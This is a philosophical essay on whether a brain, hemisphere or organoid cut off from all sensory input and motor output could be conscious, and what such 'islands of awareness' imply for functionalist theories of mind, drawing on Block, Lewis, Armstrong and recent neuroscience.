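# Islands of awareness and functionalism: can a system without inputs or outputs be conscious?

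## What an island of awareness is, and what functionalism claims

*Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) introduced the term "island of awareness" for any conscious stream or system that has no motor output and whose contents are not shaped by sensory input from the outside world or the body. Such systems matter to the philosophy of mind because of functionalism, the view that a state's causal role in a system makes it the mental state it is, whatever the system is made of. Functionalists commonly describe that role partly in terms of the senses and behaviour, and an island of awareness has no working link to either.

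Bayne and colleagues discuss three candidates for islands of awareness, none of which is an established case. One is a brain kept alive outside the skull. Vrselja and colleagues, for example, removed the brains of pigs up to four hours after death and attached them to BrainEx, a system that delivers oxygen and nutrients to the cells. Another is a hemisphere after hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the connections between a damaged hemisphere and the rest of the brain but leave the hemisphere in the skull. The third is a cerebral organoid, which is grown from stem cells and organises itself into three-dimensional tissue with some features of the developing human brain.

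"Awareness" here means phenomenal consciousness, the having of experiences. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, gives examples such as the sting of a pinch, a silently hummed tune, and the feeling of being thirsty or dizzy. There is something it is like to be in each of these states. Much mental activity lacks this feature, such as the early visual processing that recovers an object's shape from the light on the retina. Seth (2025), in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, treats "consciousness" and "awareness" as synonyms, and notes that the feeling need not have emotional content. Awareness also doesn't require wakefulness or the ability to respond, since a dreamer has experiences without either. Schwitzgebel also reports that there is no agreed definition of consciousness in terms of its causes and effects, so nobody can rule islands of awareness in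 or out from the meaning of the word alone.

### Kinds of isolation

A system can lose its inputs while keeping its outputs, or the reverse. People who go blind may still have visual imagery, visual dreams and vivid hallucinations, and electrical stimulation of the cortex can produce sights, sounds and touch sensations without using the usual sensory pathways. Bayne and colleagues knew of no patient who had lost every sensory pathway but kept the motor nerves intact. The classic example of lost output is locked-in syndrome, in which damage to the pons, part of the brainstem, severs all the motor fibres except those for blinking and vertical eye movement. Some patients lose those too, and then have no detectable way of showing what they still hear and feel.

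Dreaming largely cuts off both input and output, because the cortex shuts out most sensory signals and inhibition of the motor neurons keeps the sleeper still. At certain doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks sensation from the world and the body, yet unresponsive patients sometimes have vivid and terrifying experiences under it. In the most severe form of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammatory disease of the nerves outside the brain, patients become completely paralysed and lose much, but not all, of their sensory input.

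A person can come back from these last three conditions. Sleepers wake, the drug wears off, and some Guillain–Barré patients recover and recall having been vividly conscious while paralysed. Bayne and colleagues therefore treat such states as approximations and keep the term "island of awareness" for systems with no sensory or motor connection at all. In their three candidates the isolation is permanent, though they leave open whether reversible islands also occur, for instance in one part of a sleeping brain. The difference matters for functionalism because a sleeper's nerves and muscles are in place, and much remains true about what she would do if someone shook her. It is much less clear that anything comparable is true of a hemisphere whose fibres a surgeon has cut.

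Covert consciousness is a separate condition. According to Bayne and colleagues, roughly 15 per cent of patients in a vegetative state can alter their brain activity in response to a spoken command. These patients are not islands, however silent they are, because they still receive the command.

The candidates also differ in their history. A disconnected hemisphere developed as part of a brain that saw, heard and moved a body, whereas an organoid has never had a body or a sense organ. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, point out that some arguments against consciousness in organoids therefore do not apply to the hemisphere. If a system has to interact with the world before it can become conscious, the hemisphere may have met that condition years before the operation, but the organoid cannot have met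 it. In the organoid's favour, Bayne and colleagues note that it develops as an intact whole and does not suffer the disruption that removal or surgery causes in a brain.

Brain tissue isolated in this way can stay alive and active. The pig brains received oxygen and nutrients, and their neurons showed spontaneous synaptic activity. There was no electrical activity across the brain as a whole, but the fluid in the system contained an agent that inhibits neural firing. After hemispherotomy, the disconnected hemisphere keeps its blood supply and remains active. Colombo and colleagues recorded from ten children at least six months after surgery and found slow waves, like those of deep sleep, across the disconnected cortex. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) used brain scans to look for the default-mode network, a set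 of regions that become more active when people remember or daydream. They found much of the network's usual pattern in isolated hemispheres, but add that the pattern alone does not establish awareness.

"No input", then, means no signal from the senses or the body. It cannot mean no physical influence, because nothing is free of that. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar gives the example of Pluto, whose gravity pulls on every cell in the brain. He therefore counts a part of the brain as belonging to the brain's input surface only if the environment affects that part in a way that depends on its being part of a brain. Gravity's effect does not depend on this, and neither, plausibly, does the effect of nutrients, which would keep a liver cell alive just as well.

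Real cases don't fit the definition exactly. After a hemispherotomy, some fibres from the olfactory bulb, which handles smell, may still reach the cortex, and Bayne and colleagues allow that a few connections through the hypothalamus and the optic chiasm may survive. The blood still carries hormones to the hemisphere, and their levels vary with the state of the body. The operation also cuts the hemisphere off from the brainstem and thalamus, whose signals normally keep the cortex awake. The definition doesn't require this, and a whole brain outside the skull would still have those structures.

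### Functionalism and its rivals

According to functionalists, a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* introduces the theory by comparing mental states to mousetraps rather than diamonds. A mousetrap can be a sprung bar on a wooden board, a box, a sheet of glue or a dose of poison, as long as it can catch or kill mice. A diamond has to be carbon with a particular crystal structure, and another stone that is equally hard and clear is still not a diamond.

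Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, describes functionalism as the theory that mental states are constituted by their causal relations to one another, to sensory inputs and to behavioural outputs. This pattern of causes and effects is a state's functional role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version for pain. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause. It tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire to be rid of the state, and it leads to wincing or moaning unless some stronger desire intervenes. Whatever physical state plays this role in a creature is called the occupant of the role. The occupant may be the firing of certain nerve fibres in humans and something in silicon in an imagined Martian.

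Philosophers came to prefer functionalism to two older accounts. One was behaviourism, which held that being in a mental state is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Being thirsty, for example, is being disposed to drink when water is available. But no mental state leads to a particular behaviour by itself. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but not if she likes getting wet. Hilary Putnam, who did most to launch functionalism, went further and imagined "Super-Spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. To meet these objections, functionalists defined a mental state by its relations to other mental states as well as to stimuli and behaviour. The Super-Spartans' pain comes close to having no outputs, so anyone who uses them to argue against behaviourism already accepts that an experience can occur without its usual expression.

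The other rival was the identity theory, on which each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Putnam objected in 1967 that if pain were a single physical and chemical state, the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of that state, and no creature that cannot feel pain could be in it. It seemed far more likely that different brains do the same job in different ways. The idea that many kinds of physical state can realise one kind of mental state is called multiple realisability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* gives memory as something that is probably multiply realisable, and water as something that is not. It also records an early reply that if all instances of memory resemble one another, they may share a neural property after all. The argument from multiple realisability has met growing resistance, but it is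 still the most influential reason for being a functionalist.

An identity theorist can say that an isolated brain is conscious if its tissue is in the same state as the tissue of a conscious person. A functionalist needs to show more, because on her view the tissue matters only for the role it fills, and she has to show that this role still exists when the brain is isolated. This difficulty arises for philosophers who accept functionalism about conscious experience as well as beliefs. Those who accept it for beliefs but reject it for sensations avoid the difficulty, at least for an island's raw sensations.

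### Automata, implementation and counterfactuals

Functionalists borrowed much of their vocabulary from computing. A finite automaton is an abstract machine defined by a list of states and rules for moving between them. Block's example has two states, S1 and S2, and tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. If it receives a 1 in S1, it prints "Odd" and moves to S2; if it receives a 1 in S2, it prints "Even" and moves back to S1. In a fuller version, it can also receive a 0, which leaves its state unchanged. Being in S1 consists only in having these relations to inputs, outputs and S2, so a system made of gears, transistors or people following instructions could be in S1. Putnam's early functionalism modelled mental states on the states of such machines.

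An automaton does not need inputs. Traffic lights on a fixed timer cycle through green, amber and red, and the current state alone determines the next.

A physical system implements an automaton when it actually carries the automaton out. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs a simple account of implementation for automata without inputs. Let *f* map each physical state of the system to a formal state of the automaton. The system implements the automaton over a stretch of time if, whenever it is in a physical state *p*, that state causes it to enter a physical state *q* such that the automaton's rules lead from *f*(*p*) to *f*(*q*). Chalmers thinks this account needs repair, but he accepts its central idea that causal relations among the physical states must mirror formal relations among the automaton's states.

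Much depends on how strictly one reads "mirror". Block's notion of realisation requires a system to satisfy the right counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. In his example, someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water, and later shouts "one" again. Afterwards, one could label the bucket's physical condition at the first shout S1 and at the second S2, label the heat it gave off or absorbed "Odd" and "Even", and claim that the bucket has been counting. But had the first input been a 0, the machine would have stayed in S1, and nothing about the water makes the corresponding statement true of the bucket. An automaton without inputs has fewer such statements to satisfy, because only its states could have been different.

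### Where functionalism meets the islands

Bayne and colleagues sort theories of consciousness into externalist and internalist ones. Externalists hold that the physical basis of consciousness extends beyond the brain into the body and the environment, so they are unlikely to accept that islands are possible. Internalists place the whole basis inside the brain and can all accept islands, though they disagree about the conditions. For example, global workspace theory ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain, so on this theory an island would need large-scale bursts of activity in frontal and parietal circuits or their functional equivalents. Functionalism does not fit neatly into either group, because a philosopher may locate every mental state inside the brain and still define it by what happens at the sense organs and the muscles. Bayne and colleagues do not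 raise a problem for functionalism, but Massimini did in an interview with Farrow (2020), *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness*. He called islands "a challenge to functionalist approaches", which he described as treating the conscious brain as a device that computes on sensory inputs to produce behaviour.

Functionalists usually define a mental state, such as a pain or a visual experience, by its functional role, which consists of its sensory causes, its effects on other mental states and the behaviour it leads to. An island of awareness has no sensory input and produces no behaviour, so its states appear to lack a large part of that role. Either there are no such islands, or their states keep the role in some less obvious way, or the definition is wrong about which relations make a state the kind of state it is.

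## How inputs and outputs fix a mental state

Functionalists have two standard ways to define a mental state by its causal role. The older one uses the table of rules that defines an automaton. The newer one removes the mental words from a psychological theory and keeps the rest. Both need descriptions of inputs and outputs.

### The drinks machine

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block (1978) illustrates the first technique with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and has two internal states.

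| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Emit nothing, go to S2 | Emit a Coke, go to S1 |
| Dime | Emit a Coke, stay in S1 | Emit a Coke and a nickel, go to S1 |

A customer who puts a dime into a machine in S1 gets a Coke at once. If she puts in a nickel she gets nothing, but the machine passes into S2, where a second nickel buys the drink and a dime buys the drink with a nickel in change. We might say that S2 records a payment of five cents, but the table contains no such description. Each of its four cells holds a conditional, an if-then statement about what the machine does next, and together the four conditionals give a definition. To be in S1 is to be in the first of two states, P and Q, such that:

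- in P, a nickel yields nothing and leads to Q, and a dime yields a Coke and leads back to P;
- in Q, a nickel yields a Coke and leads to P, and a dime yields a Coke and a nickel and leads to P.

To be in S2 is to be in the second of two states related as the table specifies. Any such pair will do, and Block allows that the states could even be nonphysical. But the table specifies particular inputs and outputs, so a device fits it only if it accepts nickels and dimes and dispenses nickels and Cokes. Block jokes that one could call S1 "dime-desire" and S2 "nickel-desire". No functionalist thinks that a Coke machine desires anything, but the simplest machine functionalism defined a person's mental states in the same way, using a vastly larger table that was supposed to describe the person.

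Suppose someone welds the coin slot shut. An automaton of this sort may receive no input at all, as Block remarks of his parity counter. The table has no row for that case, so presumably the machine emits nothing and stays in whichever state it is in. Two sealed machines, one in S1 and one in S2, could therefore behave identically for years.

The two machines still differ inside, where a lever may be up in one and down in the other. But a functionalist can't say that the lever's position makes one state S1 and the other S2, because another machine might use the positions the other way round. The machines' pasts may differ too, since the one in S2 probably took a nickel before the welding. But the past isn't part of the table, and a machine that left the factory in S2 would fit it equally well.

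That leaves conditionals about what each machine would do. If a nickel reached the mechanism, the machine in S2 would release a Coke and the machine in S1 would not. Whether this is still true after the welding depends on where we imagine the coin being placed. A coin held against the welded slot would have no effect on either machine, but a coin placed directly on the mechanism behind the weld would release a Coke only from the machine in S2. If the welder had also cut the rod between the coin tray and the lever, even a coin placed there would have no effect, and the lever's position would no longer have anything to do with coins.

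The drinks machine is a poor model of a brain in that it changes state only when a coin arrives, whereas neurons keep affecting one another without any signal from outside. Suppose we add a rule that S2 lapses into S1 after a minute without a coin. A sealed machine would then move from S2 to S1 but not back, so we could tell the two states apart by their internal relations alone. But we could say only that one state gives way to another, which then lasts, and this is also true of a cooling cup of tea.

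Block mentions a further complication for the view that the mind is a more powerful kind of machine, a full Turing machine. This idealised computer reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape and moves the tape to control which symbol it reads next. If people are such machines, Block argues, the environment has to be part of the tape. Isolating a brain would then deprive it of part of its working memory as well as its inputs.

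### Taking the mental words out of a theory

A machine is in exactly one state of its table at a time, but a person can be in pain, want coffee and remember a name at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason most functionalists now define mental states by another method, which David Lewis developed from an idea of Frank Ramsey's.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the method with a detective in a country house. The detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. His listeners have never heard these names, but they can learn what they mean from the story, because each name stands for whoever did the things the detective attributes to it. He could have begun, "There exist X, Y and Z such that ...",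 which would have made his story the Ramsey sentence of his theory. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, then they are X, Y and Z, and Lewis says that they occupy the three roles. If the story doesn't come close to being true of anyone, the names refer to nobody.

This works only because the listeners already understand the rest of the story. Lewis divides a theory's vocabulary into the new terms it introduces and the old terms people understood beforehand. The old terms needn't refer to observable things, and may include mathematical words or the word "because".

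Block sets out the same procedure for psychology. Let T be a psychological theory that relates mental states M₁ to Mₙ, inputs I₁ to Iₖ and outputs O₁ to Oₘ:

T(M₁ … Mₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ)

To form the Ramsey sentence, replace each mental term with a variable, leave the input and output terms alone, and state that something answers to each variable. The symbol ∃ means "there exists":

∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ T(F₁ … Fₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ)

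If F₁₇ is the variable that replaced "pain", then the definition of pain is:

x is in pain if and only if ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁ … Fₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ) and x has F₁₇]

Block works this through for a toy theory, on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the emission of "ouch", and worry causes brow wrinkling. Replace "pain" with F₁ and "worry" with F₂, and the result is:

x is in pain if and only if ∃F₁ ∃F₂ [skin damage causes F₁, and F₁ causes "ouch", and F₁ causes F₂, and F₂ causes brow wrinkling, and x has F₁]

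"Pain" and "worry" no longer appear on the right-hand side, but "skin damage", "ouch" and "brow wrinkling" still do. The toy theory makes four causal claims, and three of them mention an input or an output. The fourth, that F₁ causes F₂, is only about internal states. On its own, it would be true of almost anything in which one state leads to another.

As Block points out, it would be easy to build a device that has artificial skin, a brow, a recording of "ouch" and two states related in the right way, but feels no pain. Functionalists agree that the toy theory is too simple. They claim that the definition holds for some richer theory, so that pain is the state that the Ramsey sentence describes.

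Lewis's candidate for the richer theory is common-sense psychology. He proposes to collect the shared platitudes about the causal relations between mental states, stimuli and motor responses. A typical one is that someone who is in certain mental states and receives certain stimuli tends, with a certain probability, to enter certain further mental states and produce certain motor responses. The definition requires only most of the platitudes to be true. But the mental terms are defined together, so if a system's states come nowhere near fitting the platitudes, none of the terms applies to it. If isolation caused a system's states to lose too much of their causal role, the system would therefore lack every state the theory names, not just the states closest to the senses.

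Because mental states are defined partly in terms of one another, a small difference in output can also affect many of them. In an example that Block takes from his work with Jerry Fodor, one person says "damn" on stubbing a toe and another says "darn". If the difference is mentally significant, their pains differ functionally because they have different effects. So do their desires to avoid pain, the beliefs that interact with those desires, and everything connected to those. The two people might then share almost no mental states. The usual remedy is to require that a person's states fit the theory only approximately, or fit only some central part of it, but nobody has a settled account of how close the fit must be or which part is central. The same question arises in a more extreme form for an island of awareness, which has lost every output.

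Functionalist definitions of particular experiences also refer to the senses and behaviour. One common strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defines a colour experience by its similarity to others. The experience of a very reddish orange is roughly the state that a colour sample within some range produces, and that leads the viewer to judge the experience more similar to that of red than to that of orange. This judgement is defined partly by its tendency to make people sort objects in certain ways. The definition therefore refers to an outside cause directly and to behaviour indirectly, through the judgement. But the Encyclopedia also suggests that the most plausible theories will define sensations such as pain by a small set of their psychological effects rather than by behavioural ones such as wincing. Such a definition would make an island's lack of behaviour less of a problem,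 though the beliefs and desires among those effects would need definitions of their own.

### Why the input and output words stay

One reason to keep these words is to avoid circularity. David Armstrong, who proposed a theory close to Lewis's in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), distinguished physical behaviour, which is anything the body merely does or undergoes, from "behaviour proper", which implies a relation to a mind. An arm going up is physical behaviour, while waving to a friend is behaviour proper. In a passage quoted in *Troubles with Functionalism*, Armstrong argues that defining the mental in terms of behaviour proper would presuppose what the definition was meant to explain. So the behaviour in the definition must be physical.

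The input and output words also give the definition its content, because once variables have replaced the mental words, only the old terms connect the definition to anything in particular. Lewis illustrates this with a story adapted from Wilfrid Sellars, in which our ancestors could talk only about external things, stimuli, and responses until a genius invented a theory of inner states to explain the regularities among them. Lewis does not believe this happened, but he adopts the working hypothesis that the story is a good myth, by which he means that our mental words mean what they would have meant had it been true. In the myth, people understand words for stimuli and responses first, and the mental words get their meaning from these. Block says that functionalism "tacks down" mental states only at the periphery, through inputs and outputs.

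Armstrong defined mental states more by their outputs than by their inputs. *Materialism, Then and Now* (Godfrey-Smith, 2020) quotes his formula that a mental state is primarily a state of the person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". Armstrong added, as a secondary formula, that only some mental states are also apt to be brought about by a certain sort of stimulus. A brain that had lost its sensory nerves but could still move a body would thus be easier for his account to accommodate than a brain that had sensory input but could not move a body. A state can also be apt to bring about behaviour without actually doing so.

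Lewis also tied mental states to behaviour to show how beliefs and desires can explain it. An explanation of an action seems to need laws, yet we usually cite only what the agent believed and wanted. Lewis's answer is that the laws are already implied. A person has beliefs and desires only if some of her states occupy the roles of belief and desire, and a state can occupy those roles only if it is causally related to behaviour in the proper lawful way. An island of awareness challenges this requirement. Because Lewis's platitudes concern tendencies, a state can satisfy them even when it produces no behaviour, but it is harder to see how it could do so if it no longer had any way to produce behaviour.

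### Two psychologies and two boundaries

Functionalists disagree about which psychological theory should define mental states. Common-sense functionalists, such as Armstrong, Lewis and Sydney Shoemaker, use what people ordinarily know about the mind, because they want to analyse what mental words mean. Psychofunctionalists, such as Fodor and Putnam, use scientific psychology. Fodor's example is the decay of memory traces, a process that a psychologist might postulate to explain forgetting and that stress or emotion might affect. On this view, a neural process counts as trace decay because of its role in the psychologist's theory, even if ordinary people have never heard of it.

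Common-sense functionalists and psychofunctionalists can locate inputs and outputs in different places. Common-sense functionalists must describe them in terms that are plausibly common knowledge, such as objects near a person and movements of her arms and legs. Psychofunctionalists may instead use signals in sensory and motor neurons, and Block notes that they may use scientific theory to decide where the inside of the organism begins. A common-sense functionalist is therefore unlikely to find inputs or outputs in a hemisphere that a surgeon has disconnected, though a psychofunctionalist can at least look for them among the remaining neurons.

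In a note to *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block suggests, while making a different argument, that each half of a normal brain may have the functional organisation of a sentient being. He remarks that each half has many input and output connections to the other half as well as to the senses and muscles, and that his argument depends on treating neural impulses as inputs and outputs. If they are, even a single neuron might have the same functional organisation as some species of insect. Such cases are harder to construct if an input has to be light falling on a sense organ or an object within its range. Hemispherotomy cuts the connections to the other hemisphere too, so a psychofunctionalist who wants to find inputs after the operation has to look inside the disconnected hemisphere.

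Functionalist theories also differ in where they locate inputs and outputs. "Long-arm" theories include the things a person perceives and handles, such as lemons or fire trucks, while "short-arm" theories stop at the body's surface or at its sensory and motor cells. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Many philosophers think its inhabitants have no beliefs about water, even if everything inside their skins is the same as in ours, and this supports long-arm theories. An argument for short-arm theories is that a thirsty person on either planet walks to the kitchen for what seems to be the same reason. An island of awareness has lost its inputs and outputs on both kinds of theory, unless a short-arm theory locates them inside the brain.

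### The role and its occupant

Suppose that the firing of certain nerve fibres, C-fibres in the traditional example, fills the pain role in human beings. Role functionalists identify pain with the property of being in some state that fills the role. Occupant functionalists, more often called realiser functionalists, identify pain in human beings with the C-fibre firing itself and use the role only to pick out that state.

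Lewis is an occupant functionalist about pain. He argues that pain is by definition the occupant of a certain causal role, and that physiology may discover that a certain neural state occupies that role. Pain would then be that neural state. He allows the occupant to differ between species, or even between individuals. Block compares "pain" to the phrase "the winning number", which may pick out 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. The numbers have nothing relevant in common except that they won, and human pain and robot pain might likewise share only a role. Lewis therefore distinguishes pain, which is the occupant, from having pain, which is the property that the human and the robot share.

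Role functionalism fits better with the original motive for the theory, since it allows creatures with very different bodies to be in literally the same mental state. Occupant functionalism makes it easier to see how pain can cause anything. If the firing of nerve fibres explains why someone winces, the further property of being in some state that plays the pain role seems to contribute nothing to the wince. Block compares this property to the provocativeness of a red cape in front of a bull. The cape's redness provokes the bull, but it would be odd to say that its provocativeness does too. Some functionalists reply that this argument sets too high a standard for causation, one that would also rule out most causes cited in biology or economics.

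The choice between these views matters for isolated brains. To say that an isolated brain is in pain, a role functionalist has to show that one of its states still plays the pain role. An occupant functionalist might need to show only that the state that used to be pain still occurs, because the role might serve to pick out the state in normal human beings, as Lewis later proposed in his discussion of a madman and a Martian. But if the role has to be filled in the individual who is in pain, the occupant functionalist also has to show that a state of the isolated brain still plays it.

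### Block's dilemma

The examples so far assume that functionalists can describe inputs and outputs such as coins, skin damage and brow wrinkling. Block argues that they have no satisfactory way of doing so, a difficulty he calls the problem of the inputs and the outputs. He calls a theory of mind chauvinist if it denies minds to systems that have them, and liberal if it grants minds to systems that lack them. He doubts that any description of inputs and outputs avoids both faults.

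Physical descriptions of inputs and outputs tend towards chauvinism. If the outputs are movements of arms and legs, the definition excludes an intelligent creature built like a snake, or one that communicates and handles things by emitting strong magnetic fields. If the inputs are neural impulses, it excludes anything without neurons, including every machine. A functionalist could list a separate description for each species, but the list wouldn't show what all creatures in pain have in common, and it would leave out creatures that might have existed but never did. For these same reasons, functionalists reject identity theories that rely on such lists.

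A functionalist could avoid chauvinism by numbering the inputs and outputs and requiring only the right causal pattern. Block offers the economy of Bolivia as a counterexample. An economy has credits and debits as its inputs and outputs, and it has a rich variety of internal states. A man rich enough to control a small country's finances might arrange them to match his own functional organisation, using any economic quantities he liked, even the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. The economy would then satisfy the definition of having a mind like his, but Block takes it as given that it wouldn't have one. The abstract description is little help to an island of awareness either, because it still requires outputs, whatever they are like.

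Block also argues that any physical description of inputs and outputs must fail. He imagines a person so badly burned that her best way of communicating is to modulate her brain waves in Morse code. Electrodes record the waves, and her audience agrees to read the pattern from an exciting thought as a dot and the pattern from a dull thought as a dash. Others might reply by producing bursts of electrical activity that give her long or short afterimages. Her brain is then an essential part of her input and output devices. But functionalists hold that the states that realise thoughts share no physical description across all possible minds. If such states can be parts of input and output devices, then inputs and outputs share no physical description either.

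A functionalist might describe the patient's output as a voltage at the scalp. But a creature with a different kind of brain would produce a different kind of signal, so the functionalist would have to add another special case for it. Block claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, not to have refuted functionalism. Functionalists shifted it in a similar way when they challenged identity theorists to name one physical state common to all creatures in pain.

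The burned patient is not an island, since messages reach her and she answers them. Her case shows that someone can lose the use of her muscles and still have an output if something outside the brain responds to what happens inside it. This makes it harder to say when a brain has no output at all. Colombo and colleagues' recordings of disconnected hemispheres also carried effects of brain activity into the outside world. Nobody in those cases was choosing thoughts to send a message, and one can reasonably insist that an output requires some such control. But a functionalist who describes outputs merely as voltages at the scalp has no obvious reason to require it.

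In his later encyclopaedia entry, Block discusses some of the ways functionalists have tried to escape the dilemma. One is to say that the theory that is true of us is also true of creatures with wheels instead of feet, because they would try to act as we do if they thought they had feet. Block replies that the definition still has to mention some output organs, and that making it neutral between all possible bodies would bring back the purely abstract description.

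Another answer uses conditional outputs. Wanting to get a ball to the end of a field might involve a tendency to kick it if one has legs, to push it if one has other limbs, and so on. Block doubts that anyone could complete the "and so on", which would have to cover every appendage an intelligent being might have. The effect of a desire also depends on how the limbs are wired to the brain. With the wrong wiring, the same desire might leave the ball stuck in the player's mouth. This second objection is relevant to isolated systems because it separates having a desire from having nerves that turn it into the usual movement.

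William Lycan suggested making the theory more specific by including much of human physiology in it. That excludes the Bolivian economy, but also Martians whose physiology is unlike ours. Lycan and others have also proposed that a state must have the right purpose as well as the right causes and effects. The states of an economy would then not qualify, because they are not *for* seeing or avoiding injury. But it is hard to say where purposes come from. Block objects that if they come from evolution, a person who discovered that her grandparents had formed by chance from particles in a swamp would have to conclude that her thoughts had no content.

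According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some description of sensory stimulation might be abstract enough to include every creature that seems to have a mind, yet concrete enough to exclude systems such as Bolivia. If no such description exists, functionalists must either argue away the intuition that such systems lack minds or accept a more chauvinist theory than they had hoped for. Some psychofunctionalists willingly accept a degree of chauvinism because they think only creatures with similar psychologies should count as sharing mental states. Pelczar prefers a liberal theory. In his perimetric functionalism, a brain-like arrangement of inputs and outputs is sufficient for a mind, whatever the internal structure.

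## The argument from isolation and the evidence for its premises

Massimini called islands of awareness a challenge to functionalism, and four premises are enough to turn the remark into an argument:

1. A state is conscious only if it plays a certain functional role.
2. That role includes relations to sensory inputs and behavioural outputs.
3. The states of an isolated system stand in no such relations.
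4. An isolated system could be conscious.

The four premises cannot all be true. Suppose that an isolated brain has an experience of red, as premise 4 allows. Premise 1 implies that the experience plays a functional role, and premise 2 implies that it must then be related to the senses and to behaviour. But premise 3 implies that it has no such relations. Any three of the premises are consistent, so denying one is enough to answer the argument.

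| Premise denied | Reply |
|---|---|
| 1. A conscious state must play a functional role | Consciousness depends on something else, such as the kind of tissue. This abandons functionalism about experience. |
| 2. The role includes inputs and outputs | Causal relations among a system's internal states are enough. |
| 3. Isolated states have no such relations | The states keep their role through what they would do if reconnected, what they do in other members of the species, or what they did in the past. Alternatively, the inputs and outputs lie at the edge of the brain and survive the isolation. |
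| 4. An isolated system could be conscious | Experience requires a body or an environment, or functionalists should simply accept that isolated systems have no experiences. |

The argument is valid only if "relations" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If it means working connections, premise 3 is true by the definition of an island, but premise 2 goes well beyond what Lewis or Armstrong proposed, since they defined mental states by what those states tend to cause. If it means tendencies, premise 2 is ordinary functionalism, but premise 3 is true only if an isolated system has lost even the tendency to respond to stimuli and produce behaviour. A sleeping person has not lost that tendency, and the claim that a disconnected hemisphere has lost it needs an argument.

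The version with working connections, called the strict definition here, counts a state as an experience only if working pathways link it to the senses and the muscles at the time. Pelczar discusses a similar theory of beliefs and desires, which he calls neo-behaviourist functionalism. On that theory, a state is a belief only if it actually gives the body the dispositions typical of a believer, so people with total paralysis have no beliefs. He knows of nobody who has endorsed it. The strict definition is still worth testing, because any better definition has to fit the cases that refute the strict one.

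### What "could" means in premise 4

How much evidence premise 4 needs depends on the kind of functionalism it is meant to refute. Pelczar describes Lewis and Armstrong as analytic functionalists, who hold that the link between mental states and behaviour is a necessary truth, knowable without experiments. If they are right about what "pain" means, and the link requires inputs and outputs in the system itself, then "an isolated brain in pain" should be a contradiction, like "a married bachelor". A coherent description of such a brain would refute them even if nobody could ever build one. But some contradictions are hard to spot, so if a description seems coherent, that is only provisional evidence that it is.

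An empirical hypothesis is harder to refute with an imagined counterexample. Before chemists discovered the composition of water, people could have imagined that it was an element, but this was no evidence that it wasn't H₂O. Likewise, a psychofunctionalist who claims to have discovered what pain is can grant that we can imagine an isolated brain in pain. In his own functionalism about experience, Pelczar claims only that, given the laws of nature, systems with the same inputs and outputs have the same experiences, so a counterexample that breaks those laws does not refute his theory. Against theories of this kind, premise 4 needs an actual island of awareness, or at least one that the laws of nature permit.

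Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, doubt that anyone knows what to imagine when asked to picture a conscious brain in a vat. They ask whether the brain consists only of neurons and their connections, or also includes the glial cells that contribute to learning and the immune cells that help regulate mood and pain. Since nobody knows the minimum that consciousness requires, they call the mere conceivability of such a brain "an empty scenario". This is a good objection to using the thought experiment as evidence about biology. It is weaker when the question is what "pain" means, because we can judge whether a description contradicts itself without knowing which cells the brain would need.

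### A ladder of disconnection

Sleep is the mildest case of isolation. On the strict definition, dreams are experiences only to the extent that some signals still pass between the brain and the world, yet people wake up and describe them. Colombo and colleagues cite three studies that woke sleepers repeatedly through the night. Depending on the study, the sleepers described a dream after 12 to 45 per cent of awakenings and said they had experienced nothing after 22 to 50 per cent. After most of the other awakenings, they felt they had been dreaming but could not say about what. The reports of nothing suggest that people don't invent a dream whenever someone wakes them, which makes the dream reports more credible.

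Ketamine can disconnect people more thoroughly, enough that surgeons can operate on patients who neither feel the incision nor move. The strict definition implies that these patients experience nothing, but some report vivid experiences afterwards. If the drug blocked their senses, the operation can't have caused those experiences.

Sleep and ketamine leave the motor pathways intact, whereas patients with locked-in syndrome have lost almost all of theirs. A patient who can still move her eyes can use them to hold a conversation, and no one doubts that she is conscious. Suppose nerve damage then leaves her unable to move them. The strict definition implies that she stops being conscious, although she can still hear everyone in the room. Bayne and colleagues see every reason to think she remains conscious.

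Massimini extends this case to full isolation in his interview with Farrow. He imagines a patient who has lost her senses as well as her movement, except for a faint blink of one eye that lets her communicate. Nobody would deny that she is conscious. He then asks why her "inner universe" should suddenly disappear if the last nerve fibre to the eyelid is cut. The argument is persuasive because the cut is so far from anything that plausibly produces experience. It is less clear how the patient would show that she was conscious before the cut, since without sensation she couldn't hear a question and observers would have to judge from unprompted blinks. The argument also leaves open how long she would stay conscious. Bayne and colleagues allow that a brain might sustain awareness for a while without outside input but need it in the longer term.

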